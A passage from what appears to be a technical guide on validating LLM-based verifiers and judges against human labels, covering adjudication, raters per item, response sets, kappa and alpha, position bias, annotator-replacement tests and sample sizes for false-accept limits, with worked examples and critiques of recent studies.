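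*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports a more reassuring result. Students in two groups accepted around 70% of the suggestions they saw, and this share stayed almost constant as they worked. The paper concludes that they remained critical. I'm not convinced, because a constant acceptance rate shows only that their trust didn't grow, not what they would have answered without a suggestion.

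Labelers can still benefit from anything the verifier detected that they missed, provided they commit to a label before seeing the verifier's verdict and see it only when someone reviews the disputed items.

### Recording reasons and adjudicating

The labeler adds a sentence or two to each label, saying which part of the rule decided it and where the evidence is. Without this note, an adjudicator has only a split vote to go on. Published studies often document their labeling poorly too. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long-form text. More than half of them didn't report whether their human reviewers agreed, and less than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

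The adjudicator reads the reasons, still without seeing the verifier's verdict, and looks for the cause of the disagreement. If a labeler overlooked a date, the adjudicator corrects the label. If the rule never mentioned deadlines, someone has to amend it and recheck the earlier batches. If the user's question lacks the information needed to answer it, the right output is a request for clarification. In other cases the labelers disagree about priorities, such as whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund at once or try troubleshooting first. Tallam seems right to argue that the institution should set these priorities instead of leaving them to a majority vote among contractors.

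Adjudication misses errors that the labelers share, because it only covers items on which they disagree. If two labelers each mislabel 15% of items independently, they disagree on 25.5% of items and are both wrong on about 2%. If they share a misreading of the rule, they disagree less and are both wrong more often, so higher agreement doesn't always mean more accurate labels. The adjudicator should therefore also review a random sample of the items on which the labelers agree.

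### How many labelers an item needs

When an item has a right answer and labelers err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote follows from the binomial distribution.

| Chance that one labeler is right | 1 labeler | 3 labelers | 5 labelers | 9 labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85.0% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

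Adding labelers helps a lot when each is fairly accurate, but only a little when each is barely better than chance. On items where most people miss the same detail, adding labelers makes the label worse, and the money is better spent on better evidence or more skilled labelers.

A third labeler can change the result only if the first two disagree. Adding a third only for items where they disagree gives the same final labels as using three for every item, and if each labeler is 85% accurate, it takes an average of 2.26 labels per item instead of 3.

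The calculation is different when the aim is to capture a range of opinion. In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between covering more items and having more raters per item. They built a simulator because few datasets have enough ratings per item to test different splits.

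For each item, the simulator draws a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a rater calls a comment toxic. It draws the human ratings and model A's answers from those same probabilities, so A is an ideal imitation of the raters. Model B's probabilities mix the item's probabilities with random noise. The simulator then scores both models against the human ratings and estimates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good. A good split of the budget gives a low p-value, because B really is worse.

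The team fitted the simulator to five sets of real ratings: toxicity in social media comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensiveness as judged by people from 21 countries, and two questions about tweets on jobs. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

The best split depended mainly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy compares a model's most common answer with the raters'. Total variation compares the full distributions by adding up the differences between the shares that each answer receives. Suppose 70% of raters call a comment toxic, model A says "toxic" 70% of the time, and model B says it 55% of the time. Given enough ratings, "toxic" is the most common answer from the raters and both models, so the models get the same accuracy score. Their total variation from the raters still differs, at 0 for A and 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30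 for B.

Extra raters per item can therefore hurt when the measure is accuracy, because they make the majority answers more stable, which lets the worse model score closer to the better one, and they use up ratings that could have gone to other items. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less when model B was 30% noise, and the best number of raters per item at that budget.

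| Ratings | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* summarized the result as showing that each item needs at least ten raters. That fits the results for total variation but not for accuracy. One or two raters per item gave the best results for accuracy on four of the five sets, and the article later recommends few raters for accuracy.

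The figures for total variation shouldn't be copied either. Dividing the total ratings by the raters per item leaves one to eight items, which is too few to validate a verifier. So few can be enough in the simulator because it draws all items from one fitted distribution, but real tasks include kinds of item that a tiny sample would miss. The best split between items and raters also depends on the statistic. The confidence interval for total variation was narrowest with one to eight raters per item, far fewer than the number that gave the lowest p-values. Pandita and colleagues tried only one kind of noise and didn't collect new ratings to check the results.

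The simulator also draws every rating independently, as if each came from a different person. In practice, one person labels many items and may be lenient or strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), also from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, found that ignoring this makes p-values substantially too low, so a difference between models looks more certain than it is. It recommends that people who build evaluation datasets seriously consider using more annotators per item.

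For a verifier that accepts or rejects outputs with a right answer, a sensible default is to use two labelers and a tie-breaker, and spend the rest of the budget on labeling more items. If the verifier has to reflect how people's opinions are divided, the developer needs dozens of raters on at least some items.

### Items with more than one defensible answer

Some disagreements remain after the adjudicator corrects the mistakes. One way to find them is to show each labeler the other's written reason. A labeler who overlooked something will usually withdraw the label, but if both keep their labels and the rule supports each one, the item may have no single correct label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two causes of this. The item can be ambiguous because it lacks the context needed to tell what the speaker meant, or the rule can be vague because it uses a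 poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which even one person may consider several ratings correct. Most labeling tasks force that person to pick one, which loses information. Suppose 40% of labelers call a comment toxic and 60% call it not toxic. If everyone in the 60% rejects "toxic", then 40% of people accept that rating. If 30% of them would also have accepted "toxic", the figure is 40% + 0.3 × 60%, or 58%. A filter that removes a comment when at least half of people accept "toxic" should keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the forced choices are identical.

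Their remedy is the response set, in which a rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. This can change which judge looks better, as a small example shows. Judges A and B rate 100 comments, of which 40 are plainly toxic, 40 are plainly harmless and 20 can be read either way. Both judges get the plain cases right. The table shows the other 20.

| | Forced to choose one answer | Response set |
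|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly "not toxic" | Both answers |
| Judge A | "Not toxic" | "Not toxic" only |
| Judge B | "Toxic" | Both answers |

A agrees with the majority of forced choices on all 100 comments and B on 80, so a developer who relied on those labels would pick A. B agrees with the response sets on all 100 and A on 80. A platform that wants to remove every comment with a defensible toxic reading should remove 60. Using the judges' response sets, B removes all 60, while A misses 20.

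For each answer, Guerdan and colleagues take the share of raters who include it in their response sets and subtract the judge's share. They then square the differences and average them over the items to measure agreement. In the example, A's share differs from the raters' share by 1 on a single answer for 20 of the 100 comments, so A's error is 0.2. B's error is 0.

An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports tests of eight commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second worst. When measured with response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. The final version covers nine LLMs and reports a largest gap of 31%. The ranking didn't always change, and on one language-inference task the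 same judge came first under both methods.

An important limitation of these results is that nobody collected response sets from people. The team inferred them from existing forced-choice labels, using a range of assumptions about how many raters would also have accepted the other answer. They based that range on the behavior of LLMs, which they could ask for both forced choices and response sets. The experiments show that forced choice can select the wrong judge if people and LLMs settle doubtful cases differently, but not how often this happens with real labelers.

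The simplest fix is often to change the labeling rule by adding a "maybe" option and telling labelers to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A single choice then records everything that a response set would. If forced-choice labels already exist, the developer can collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings for a small sample of items. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as full response sets did. Response sets may take labelers more effort, which raises the cost.

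If a verifier can only accept or reject, its developer needs a policy for items where either answer is defensible. In the example, the share of comments to remove is 40% if the platform gives writers the benefit of the doubt and 60% if it doesn't. The policy changes the base rate as well as the labels, so the developer should choose it before using the base rate to compute any error limit.

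## Measuring agreement with human labelers

The simplest measure of agreement between a verifier and its labelers is the share of outputs on which they give the same answer. In the running example (1,000 outputs, 700 of them correct, 95% sensitivity, 80% specificity), that share is 90.5%. Some of this agreement would occur even if the verifier's verdicts were unrelated to the outputs. The verifier accepts 72.5% of the outputs, and the labelers call 70% correct. If the verifier accepted the same number at random, both would label 0.725 × 0.7 = 50.75% of outputs correct and 0.275 × 0.3 = 8.25% incorrect, so they would agree on 59% by chance.

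Cohen's kappa is the gain over chance agreement, divided by the largest gain possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The verifier gains 31.5 percentage points out of a possible 41, so its kappa is 0.77. Agreement worse than chance would make it negative.

### Why the same verifier gets different kappas

The next table keeps the verifier's sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only the share of outputs that are correct.

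| Correct outputs | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 0.68 |
| 70% | 90.5% | 59.0% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 84.5% | 53.0% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 68.0% | 0.42 |

The gain over chance equals 2 × b × (1 − b) × J, where b is the base rate and J is Youden's J, which is always 0.75 here. The product b × (1 − b) is 0.21 at a base rate of 70% and 0.09 at 10%. The verifier's gain therefore falls from 31.5 points to 13.5, while the largest possible gain falls only from 41 points to 32.

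High raw agreement can come with a low kappa, which statisticians sometimes call a paradox. The low kappa is appropriate here because about two in three of the verifier's accepts are wrong at a base rate of 10%. Two verifiers' kappas are comparable only if both verifiers judged the same items.

On the commonly used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and one from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". The example verifier could get either label depending on the base rate, but the labels make that dependence easy to forget.

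### Agreement among several labelers

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha works for any number. Alpha also allows for items that some raters skipped, and it can treat a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. When every item has the same number of labels, observed disagreement is the chance that two labels of the same item differ. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn from the full set differ.

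Suppose three people label 10 items. All three say "correct" on six items and "incorrect" on two, and they split two to one for "correct" on the other two. Each item has three pairs of labels, and each split item has two pairs that disagree, so 4 of the 30 pairs disagree, or 13.3%. Of the 30 labels, 22 are "correct" and 8 are "incorrect", so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 22 × 8 / (30 × 29), or 40.5%. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.133 / 0.405, or 0.67.

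For two raters, alpha and kappa can differ slightly because alpha pools the raters' label frequencies and kappa keeps them separate. In the running example, both are 0.77 at a base rate of 70%. At a base rate of 10%, where the verifier accepts far more often than the labelers do, alpha is 0.39 and kappa is 0.42.

Alpha is useful for measuring how well people agree with each other before the verifier is included. Adding the verifier as a fourth rater and reporting one alpha for the group is less useful, because three of the six pairs would then include only people, and good agreement among them could hide a bad verifier.

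### Which coefficients repeat each other

Papers on LLM judges often report several correlation coefficients next to accuracy and kappa. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that most of these coefficients are equal for accept-or-reject verdicts. Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the Matthews correlation coefficient and the phi coefficient all have the same value, provided that the labels and the verdicts each include at least one accept and one reject.

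The reason is that two values leave nothing to rank. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's computed on ranks, and ranking a list of zeros and ones only replaces them with two other numbers, which doesn't affect a correlation. Kendall's coefficient counts the pairs of items that the two raters put in the same order and subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders. With two values, that difference is the number of correct accepts times the number of correct rejects, minus false accepts times false rejects. The same quantity is the numerator of phi:

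phi = (correct accepts × correct rejects − false accepts × false rejects) / √(product of the four row and column totals).

In the running example this is (665 × 240 − 60 × 35) / √(700 × 300 × 725 × 275), or 0.77. A paper that reported all five coefficients would be presenting one piece of evidence as if it were five. In Rao and Callison-Burch's survey of 24 papers, those that reported several correlations mostly used graded scores, for which the coefficients do differ, so this duplication may be less common than the warning suggests.

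Kappa has the same numerator as phi, apart from a factor of two, but a different denominator. As a result, kappa is never further from zero than phi, and the two are equal when the verifier accepts outputs as often as the labelers do (or when both are zero). If kappa and phi differ, the verifier and the labelers accept outputs at different rates. At a base rate of 70%, the example verifier accepts 72.5% of outputs, and kappa and phi both round to 0.77. At a base rate of 10%, it accepts 27.5%, with phi at 0.50 and kappa at 0.42.

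The gap doesn't show whether the verifier is too lenient or too strict. Suppose another verifier also makes 665 correct accepts and 240 correct rejects, but has 35 false accepts and 60 false rejects, the reverse of the running example. Its accuracy, kappa and phi are the same as the example verifier's, although their errors would cause very different harm at a release gate. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing the confusion matrix, or at least precision and recall, with any coefficient.

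Kappa can be calculated in more than one way for a rubric with several criteria. A developer can pool every decision, average the kappas of the separate criteria, or first combine the criteria into one verdict per output. With pooling, good agreement on a common, easy criterion can hide poor agreement on a rare, hard one. If the combined verdict decides whether an output passes, its kappa is the one to set a target for.

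### Verdicts of "cannot assess"

Some judges can also answer "cannot assess" when the evidence is insufficient. Rao and Callison-Burch found that papers handle these answers differently and almost never explain why. The example Rao and Callison-Burch work through has 100 items, and a criterion is either met or unmet for each.

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
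| Human: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Human: unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Human: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

One option is to drop every item on which either side abstained. This leaves 70 items, with 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.42, and measures how well the judge does when both sides give a verdict. The result can overstate the performance of a judge that abstains on hard items, so it needs to be reported with coverage, the share of items that remain. A judge with a kappa of 0.8 on 95% of items is better than one with the same kappa on half of them.

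Counting "cannot assess" as "unmet" keeps all 100 items and gives 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.39. This suits a system that blocks any output the judge can't assess, because it measures whether the final decisions match. But it no longer distinguishes items the judge lacked the evidence to assess from items it confidently rejected.

Keeping three separate answers gives 60% agreement and a kappa of 0.37, and measures whether the judge abstains on the same items as people do. The ordinary kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad, so a developer who thinks that confusing "met" with "unmet" is worse than abstaining has to assign weights. People and judges may also abstain for different reasons. A judge typically lacks evidence, while a person may find the criterion itself unclear. (An item with two reasonable answers is a different case, for which the response sets described earlier are better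 suited.)

The three kappas are close in this example, but they may not be in others. The developer should choose the treatment that matches what the system does with an unassessed output, and choose it before seeing the results.

### Agreement, rank and consistency across 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs in March and April 2026. On each benchmark, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labeled with human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs labeled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

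| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10.2 points |

Norman and colleagues mainly conclude that raw agreement overstates how well judges discriminate, by 34 to 41 points for every judge on MT-Bench. The direction is right, but much of that gap probably comes from the handling of ties rather than from chance agreement. MT-Bench allows ties, and the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third for three balanced answers. At that level, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48, which corresponds to raw agreement of only 65%. Judges that rarely call a tie when people do would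 produce this pattern.

The other two benchmarks are easier to interpret. When two answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the judge's error rate. The judges disagreed with the RewardBench labels on 8.8% of pairs on average, close to the reported gap of 10.2 points. On such a set, chance correction matters less as judges become more accurate, and hardly at all for a judge that is almost always right.

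The paper also attributes the large MT-Bench gap to balanced labels, on the mistaken grounds that they raise chance agreement. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, which in the table of base rates above is 50% when half of the outputs are correct and 80% when nine in ten are.

RewardBench is a good example of how extreme label imbalance affects kappa. Its standard software put every preferred answer first, so the right label was "first" on every item. Kappa is then zero for every judge, however good. Norman and colleagues had predicted kappas of 0.05 or less on this benchmark. After they randomized the positions, the lowest kappa was 0.62.

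#### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Eleven of the 21 judges moved by four or more places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places, though the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge in the top three on every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second, first and fourth.

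Some of this movement is noise. The MT-Bench kappas of neighboring judges differ by only 0.007 on average. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a rough standard error for one of these kappas is 0.015, so many judges could change places on that list with a different sample of comparisons.

Llama's drop is too large to explain that way. Its raw agreement fell from 84% on MT-Bench to 66% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 85% to 96%. MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences, and JudgeBench measures whether the judge can identify the correct answer. A developer who picked Llama for how well it matched people would have got one of the worst judges of correctness in the study. Validation labels therefore have to record the same quality the verifier will judge in use.

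#### Consistent judges that are biased

Norman and colleagues had 17 of the judges repeat their verdicts three to five times at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model's output nearly deterministic. They also showed each pair of answers in both orders, because a sound judge should prefer the same answer whichever comes first.

Qwen 3 8B had nearly perfect test-retest reliability, with an alpha of 0.992 across repeated runs on MT-Bench. But swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988, and the swap changed 12% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 22% on JudgeBench. Repeated runs can't reveal this sensitivity to order, because even a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdicts every time.

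The paper's main measure of this bias is the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in the first position. The bias is 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These values don't match the flip rates under the stated definition, because without ties a bias of 0.192 requires at least 38% of verdicts to flip. The flip rate is also easier to interpret.

Harder items can reveal instability that doesn't show up on easier ones. Llama 3.3 70B changed 8% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25% on the harder JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 changed 4% and 2%. The study found almost no tendency to favor longer answers, with correlations between length and verdict below 0.011, but it used only one prompt template. It also turned off or limited reasoning in the models that have it, so the results may not apply to the same judges with reasoning on.

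Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum procedure for validating a judge:

- Report kappa or alpha next to raw agreement.
- Run each comparison in both orders.
- Repeat the evaluation at least three times.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one for preference and one for correctness.
- Before calling a highly repeatable judge reliable, check its position bias.

A verifier that accepts or rejects one output at a time can't be biased by answer order, but a developer can still run a similar test by reordering the rubric's criteria or reformatting the output and counting how many verdicts change, since none should.

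### Whether the verifier can replace a labeler

A kappa of 0.6 may be poor on one task but match human agreement on another, so several teams compare how well a judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 54 LLMs. Three experts each scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with reference answers, and the LLMs did the same. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.801.

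A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 judges did. Correlation isn't sufficient, because a judge that scored every answer somewhat too low could still correlate highly with the experts. Han and colleagues therefore used kappa in the second step, measuring how many standard deviations each judge's average kappa with the experts was from the experts' average kappa with each other. Twenty-three judges came within one standard deviation and count as "human-like". Four were more than one standard deviation above the experts' average and count as "super-consistent". These 27 form the top tier.

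The size of the top tier depends heavily on the cut-off. A cut-off of half a standard deviation would have reduced the tier to 18 judges, and one of 1.96 standard deviations would have expanded it to 33. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts, so it is an unreliable unit for setting the cut-off.

Han and colleagues admit that their benchmark can't determine whether the super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or oversimplify. If each labeler is right 90% of the time and errs independently, two labelers agree on 82% of accept-or-reject items, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 90%. An excellent judge would therefore agree with labelers unusually often, but so would a judge that had learned their shared prejudices.

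#### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test that compares an LLM judge with human annotators and gives a yes-or-no result. The test requires at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

The test sets aside one annotator and compares that person with the LLM. On each item, whichever of the two matches more of the remaining annotators scores a point, and both score if they tie. The LLM beats the annotator if the share of items on which it scores is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin. The margin reflects how much cheaper the LLM is. The paper uses 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The procedure repeats for each annotator, with a correction for running several tests, and the LLM passes if it beats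 at least half of the annotators.

The margin can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the LLM does better than a given annotator on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. The LLM then does at least as well as the annotator on 85% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the LLM on 90%. With a margin of 0.2, the result is significant (a p-value of about 0.002) and the LLM wins. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.16 and the LLM does not win. The larger margin lets the LLM win despite doing slightly worse than the annotator. That is reasonable if the savings are worth it, but it is misleading if a reader takes "passed" to mean "as good as an expert".

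Calderon and colleagues tested LLMs from 2024 on ten datasets. With a suitable prompt, at least one LLM passed on nine of them. None of those models is current, so the procedure will stay useful longer than the results.

#### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test needs to know who wrote each label, and enough labels from each person. Crowdsourced data often lack both. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, found that 11 of the 20 datasets they assembled didn't meet the requirements of earlier tests. Their replacement, AltRA-Test, needs only three or more human labels per item, from anyone. It works as follows:

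1. Draw a new sample of items from the labeled set, with replacement, until it is as large as the original. Some items will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each drawn item, pick three of its human labels at random. These form the human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one randomly chosen label with the LLM's. This forms the mixed panel.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel over all drawn items.
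5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add a margin, which is 10% of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha).
6. Repeat all of this many times (300 in the experiments). The LLM passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

With a human alpha of 0.67, the disagreement is 0.33 and the margin is 0.033, so the mixed panel's alpha can be as low as about 0.64. An LLM passes only if nearly all of the resamples stay above this limit, so one whose average is only just above it will fail.

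If the label frequencies stay about the same, the 10% margin on the panel's disagreement allows the LLM to disagree with people about 15% more often than they disagree with each other. This is because only two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the LLM.

Omar and colleagues chose the margin using simulations in which they knew the true labels. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of simulated LLMs that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the more accurate LLMs. AltRA-Test also produced better decisions than the alternative annotator test in these simulations, but all three designers of the earlier test also helped design AltRA-Test, so no separate team argued for the older method.

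They then tried 18 LLMs on datasets of text, images, audio and video, with up to 300 items from each. When the LLMs reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35.3%. When each judge used whichever prompting method worked best for it, the figure rose to 95, or 47.3%. The second figure is probably a little optimistic, because trying up to five methods on the same items gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. A developer who selects a prompt this way should confirm the result on new items.

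Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61. A task on which humans agree closely is well defined for people but may still be hard for an LLM.

Very low human agreement makes the test too lenient, because the margin grows with disagreement. In the simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Several of the real datasets are in that range, including one of preferences between generated videos, at 0.04. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

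A verifier can also pass against the whole pool of labelers but fail against some groups within it. On a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four LLMs passed with their best prompts. When the test was repeated within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. If a verifier's verdicts affect different groups of users, its developer should require a pass in each group, which takes at least three labels per item from every group.

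### Distance from an expert's grade

When a judge gives grades, the size of its errors matters as well as their number. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, measured the average distance between an LLM's grade and an expert's, scaled so that tasks can be compared. The study compared five ways of setting up an LLM grader, using student essays, two sets of biology tasks and a set of attempts to get harmful answers out of a chatbot.

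Giving the model one complete rubric was the simplest method and worked best, reducing the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria and rewriting the prompt automatically both did consistently worse. A developer whose judge disagrees with experts should therefore try a single clear rubric before building anything more elaborate.

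In several cases this grader was at least as accurate as people without expert training, and it used less than a thousandth of the time and money. Dev and colleagues describe the human comparison as a small, preliminary pilot. Nonexperts are also a low standard for specialized biology, and the researchers urge developers to validate their graders against domain experts before using them.

Unlike kappa, average distance doesn't correct for chance. Suppose experts grade essays from 1 to 5 and give 60% of them a 3, 20% a 2 and 20% a 4. A grader that gives every essay a 3 is off by only 0.4 points on average, a tenth of the scale's range, but its kappa is zero. A developer who reports average distance should also report the result for a constant grade, so that readers can see how much better the judge does.

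### Errors that verifiers share with people

Agreement with human labelers is decent evidence of correctness when the labelers are nearly always right. One dataset in the AltRA-Test study, a set of small photographs, has independent true labels, and people matched those labels 94% of the time. Nine combinations of an LLM and a prompt were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of these passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. That is encouraging, but people's labels are easiest to trust on tasks like recognizing an object in a photograph.

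When labelers all miss the same flaw, the worse of two verifiers can agree with them more. Suppose that 50 of the 300 incorrect outputs in the running example have such a flaw, so the labelers mark 750 outputs as correct. One verifier also misses the flaw and matches the labels on every item. Its kappa is 1, but it accepts those 50 incorrect outputs, a false-accept rate of 16.7%. Another verifier is right about all 1,000 outputs, but its kappa is 0.875 because it disagrees with the labelers on those 50.

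Any test that uses only those labels will rank the flawed verifier first, and a larger sample will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that an LLM shares with the annotators. To find such errors, a developer needs some items whose correct answers don't depend on the labelers' judgment, such as outputs with deliberately planted mistakes.

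## Showing that the target is met, and correcting for the errors that remain

A verifier that gets 95 of 100 test items right may not be 95% accurate. If its true accuracy were 90%, it would still score 95 or better about one time in 17. The 95% confidence interval for this result, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with it, runs from about 89% to 98%. So the result doesn't show that the verifier meets a target of 95%, or even 90%.

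### Running the test

The developer should first fix everything that affects the verdict: the prompt, the model version, the tools, the sampling settings and any cut-off. Changing any of these produces a different verifier, which needs its own test. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which people and AI agents work together, uses GPT-4.1 as its judge throughout the main experiments, with fixed rubrics and deterministic settings. Sampling settings matter because a judge can give different verdicts on the same case. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when it ran at temperature 1, a setting that adds randomness.

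The test items must be new to the people who tuned the verifier. Once a developer has read the verifier's mistakes on a set of items and edited the prompt in response, that set can no longer serve as a test.

The developer then writes down the target, the number of items and the rule for passing. The rule should require the confidence bound to meet the target. For a false-accept limit of 2%, the upper 95% bound on the false-accept rate must be 2% or lower. If the rule instead compares the measured rate with the limit, as the 30-dialogue gate described earlier does, a verifier whose true rate is close to the limit passes or fails by chance.

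The necessary sample size is easiest to calculate when the verifier makes no false accepts in the test. A verifier with a true false-accept rate of f rejects all of n incorrect outputs with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The test rules out f once that probability is 5% or less, which takes roughly 3 / f incorrect outputs. The table gives exact numbers, including the larger samples needed if the verifier makes one or two false accepts.

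| Limit on the false-accept rate | Incorrect outputs needed, no false accepts | One false accept | Two false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Only incorrect outputs count toward these numbers. If 70% of outputs are correct, people have to label about 500 random outputs to find 149 incorrect ones, and if 95% are correct, about 3,000. At the 70% rate, the roughly 100 items that AltRA-Test needs would include about 30 incorrect outputs, too few to show a false-accept rate much below 10%. A target for sensitivity needs the same calculation with correct outputs.

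These are minimum sizes, and a good verifier will often fail a test this small. A verifier with a true false-accept rate of 1%, half the limit in the third row, has a 22% chance of rejecting all 149 incorrect outputs. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 970 incorrect outputs and a rule that allows up to 12 false accepts. The developer has to choose the size in advance, because adding items until the verifier passes gives a bad verifier several chances to pass.

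### Fifty-two items without a false accept

*D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 565 tasks in which AI agents analyze scientific data. Before a task entered the dataset, GPT-5.2 judged whether the output of the task's reference solution was complete and meaningful. To check these judgments, one of the researchers labeled 52 of the outputs. GPT-5.2 and the researcher agreed on 48 (kappa 0.85), and in all four disagreements GPT-5.2 rejected an output that the researcher accepted. The paper concludes that the judge may discard some valid tasks but doesn't allow low-quality outputs into the dataset.

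The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Four false rejects and the reported sensitivity of 0.87 imply that the researcher accepted about 31 outputs and rejected about 21. Only those 21 could have produced a false accept. A judge with a false-accept rate of 13% would reject all 21 about one time in 20, so the test can't rule out a rate that high.

The difference could matter, because the judge passed 565 of 1,263 outputs. If it accepted 87% of good outputs and 13% of bad ones, about 95 of those 565 would be bad, or one in six. Nothing suggests that the true number is that large, but the validation doesn't rule it out.

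Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dataset's other verifiers, which are scripts that determine whether an agent's solution passes. Moussa and colleagues compared them with scripts that PhD students spent 175 person-hours writing for 50 tasks. The two sets gave the same verdict on 87.5% of 424 solutions. A script that rejected every solution would have matched the students' verdicts on 86.1%, because the students' scripts passed only about 59.

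The published rates imply that the model-written scripts accepted about 39 of the 59 correct solutions and 33 of the 365 incorrect ones, so their precision was only about 54%. These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the accepted solutions as "reliably corresponding" to those the students' scripts would accept.

### How the sample affects the result

The 424 solutions come from only 50 tasks, and the same script checks every solution to a task. If a script has a wrong threshold, it can misjudge all the solutions to that task in the same way, as the broken verifiers in Yin and colleagues' study did.

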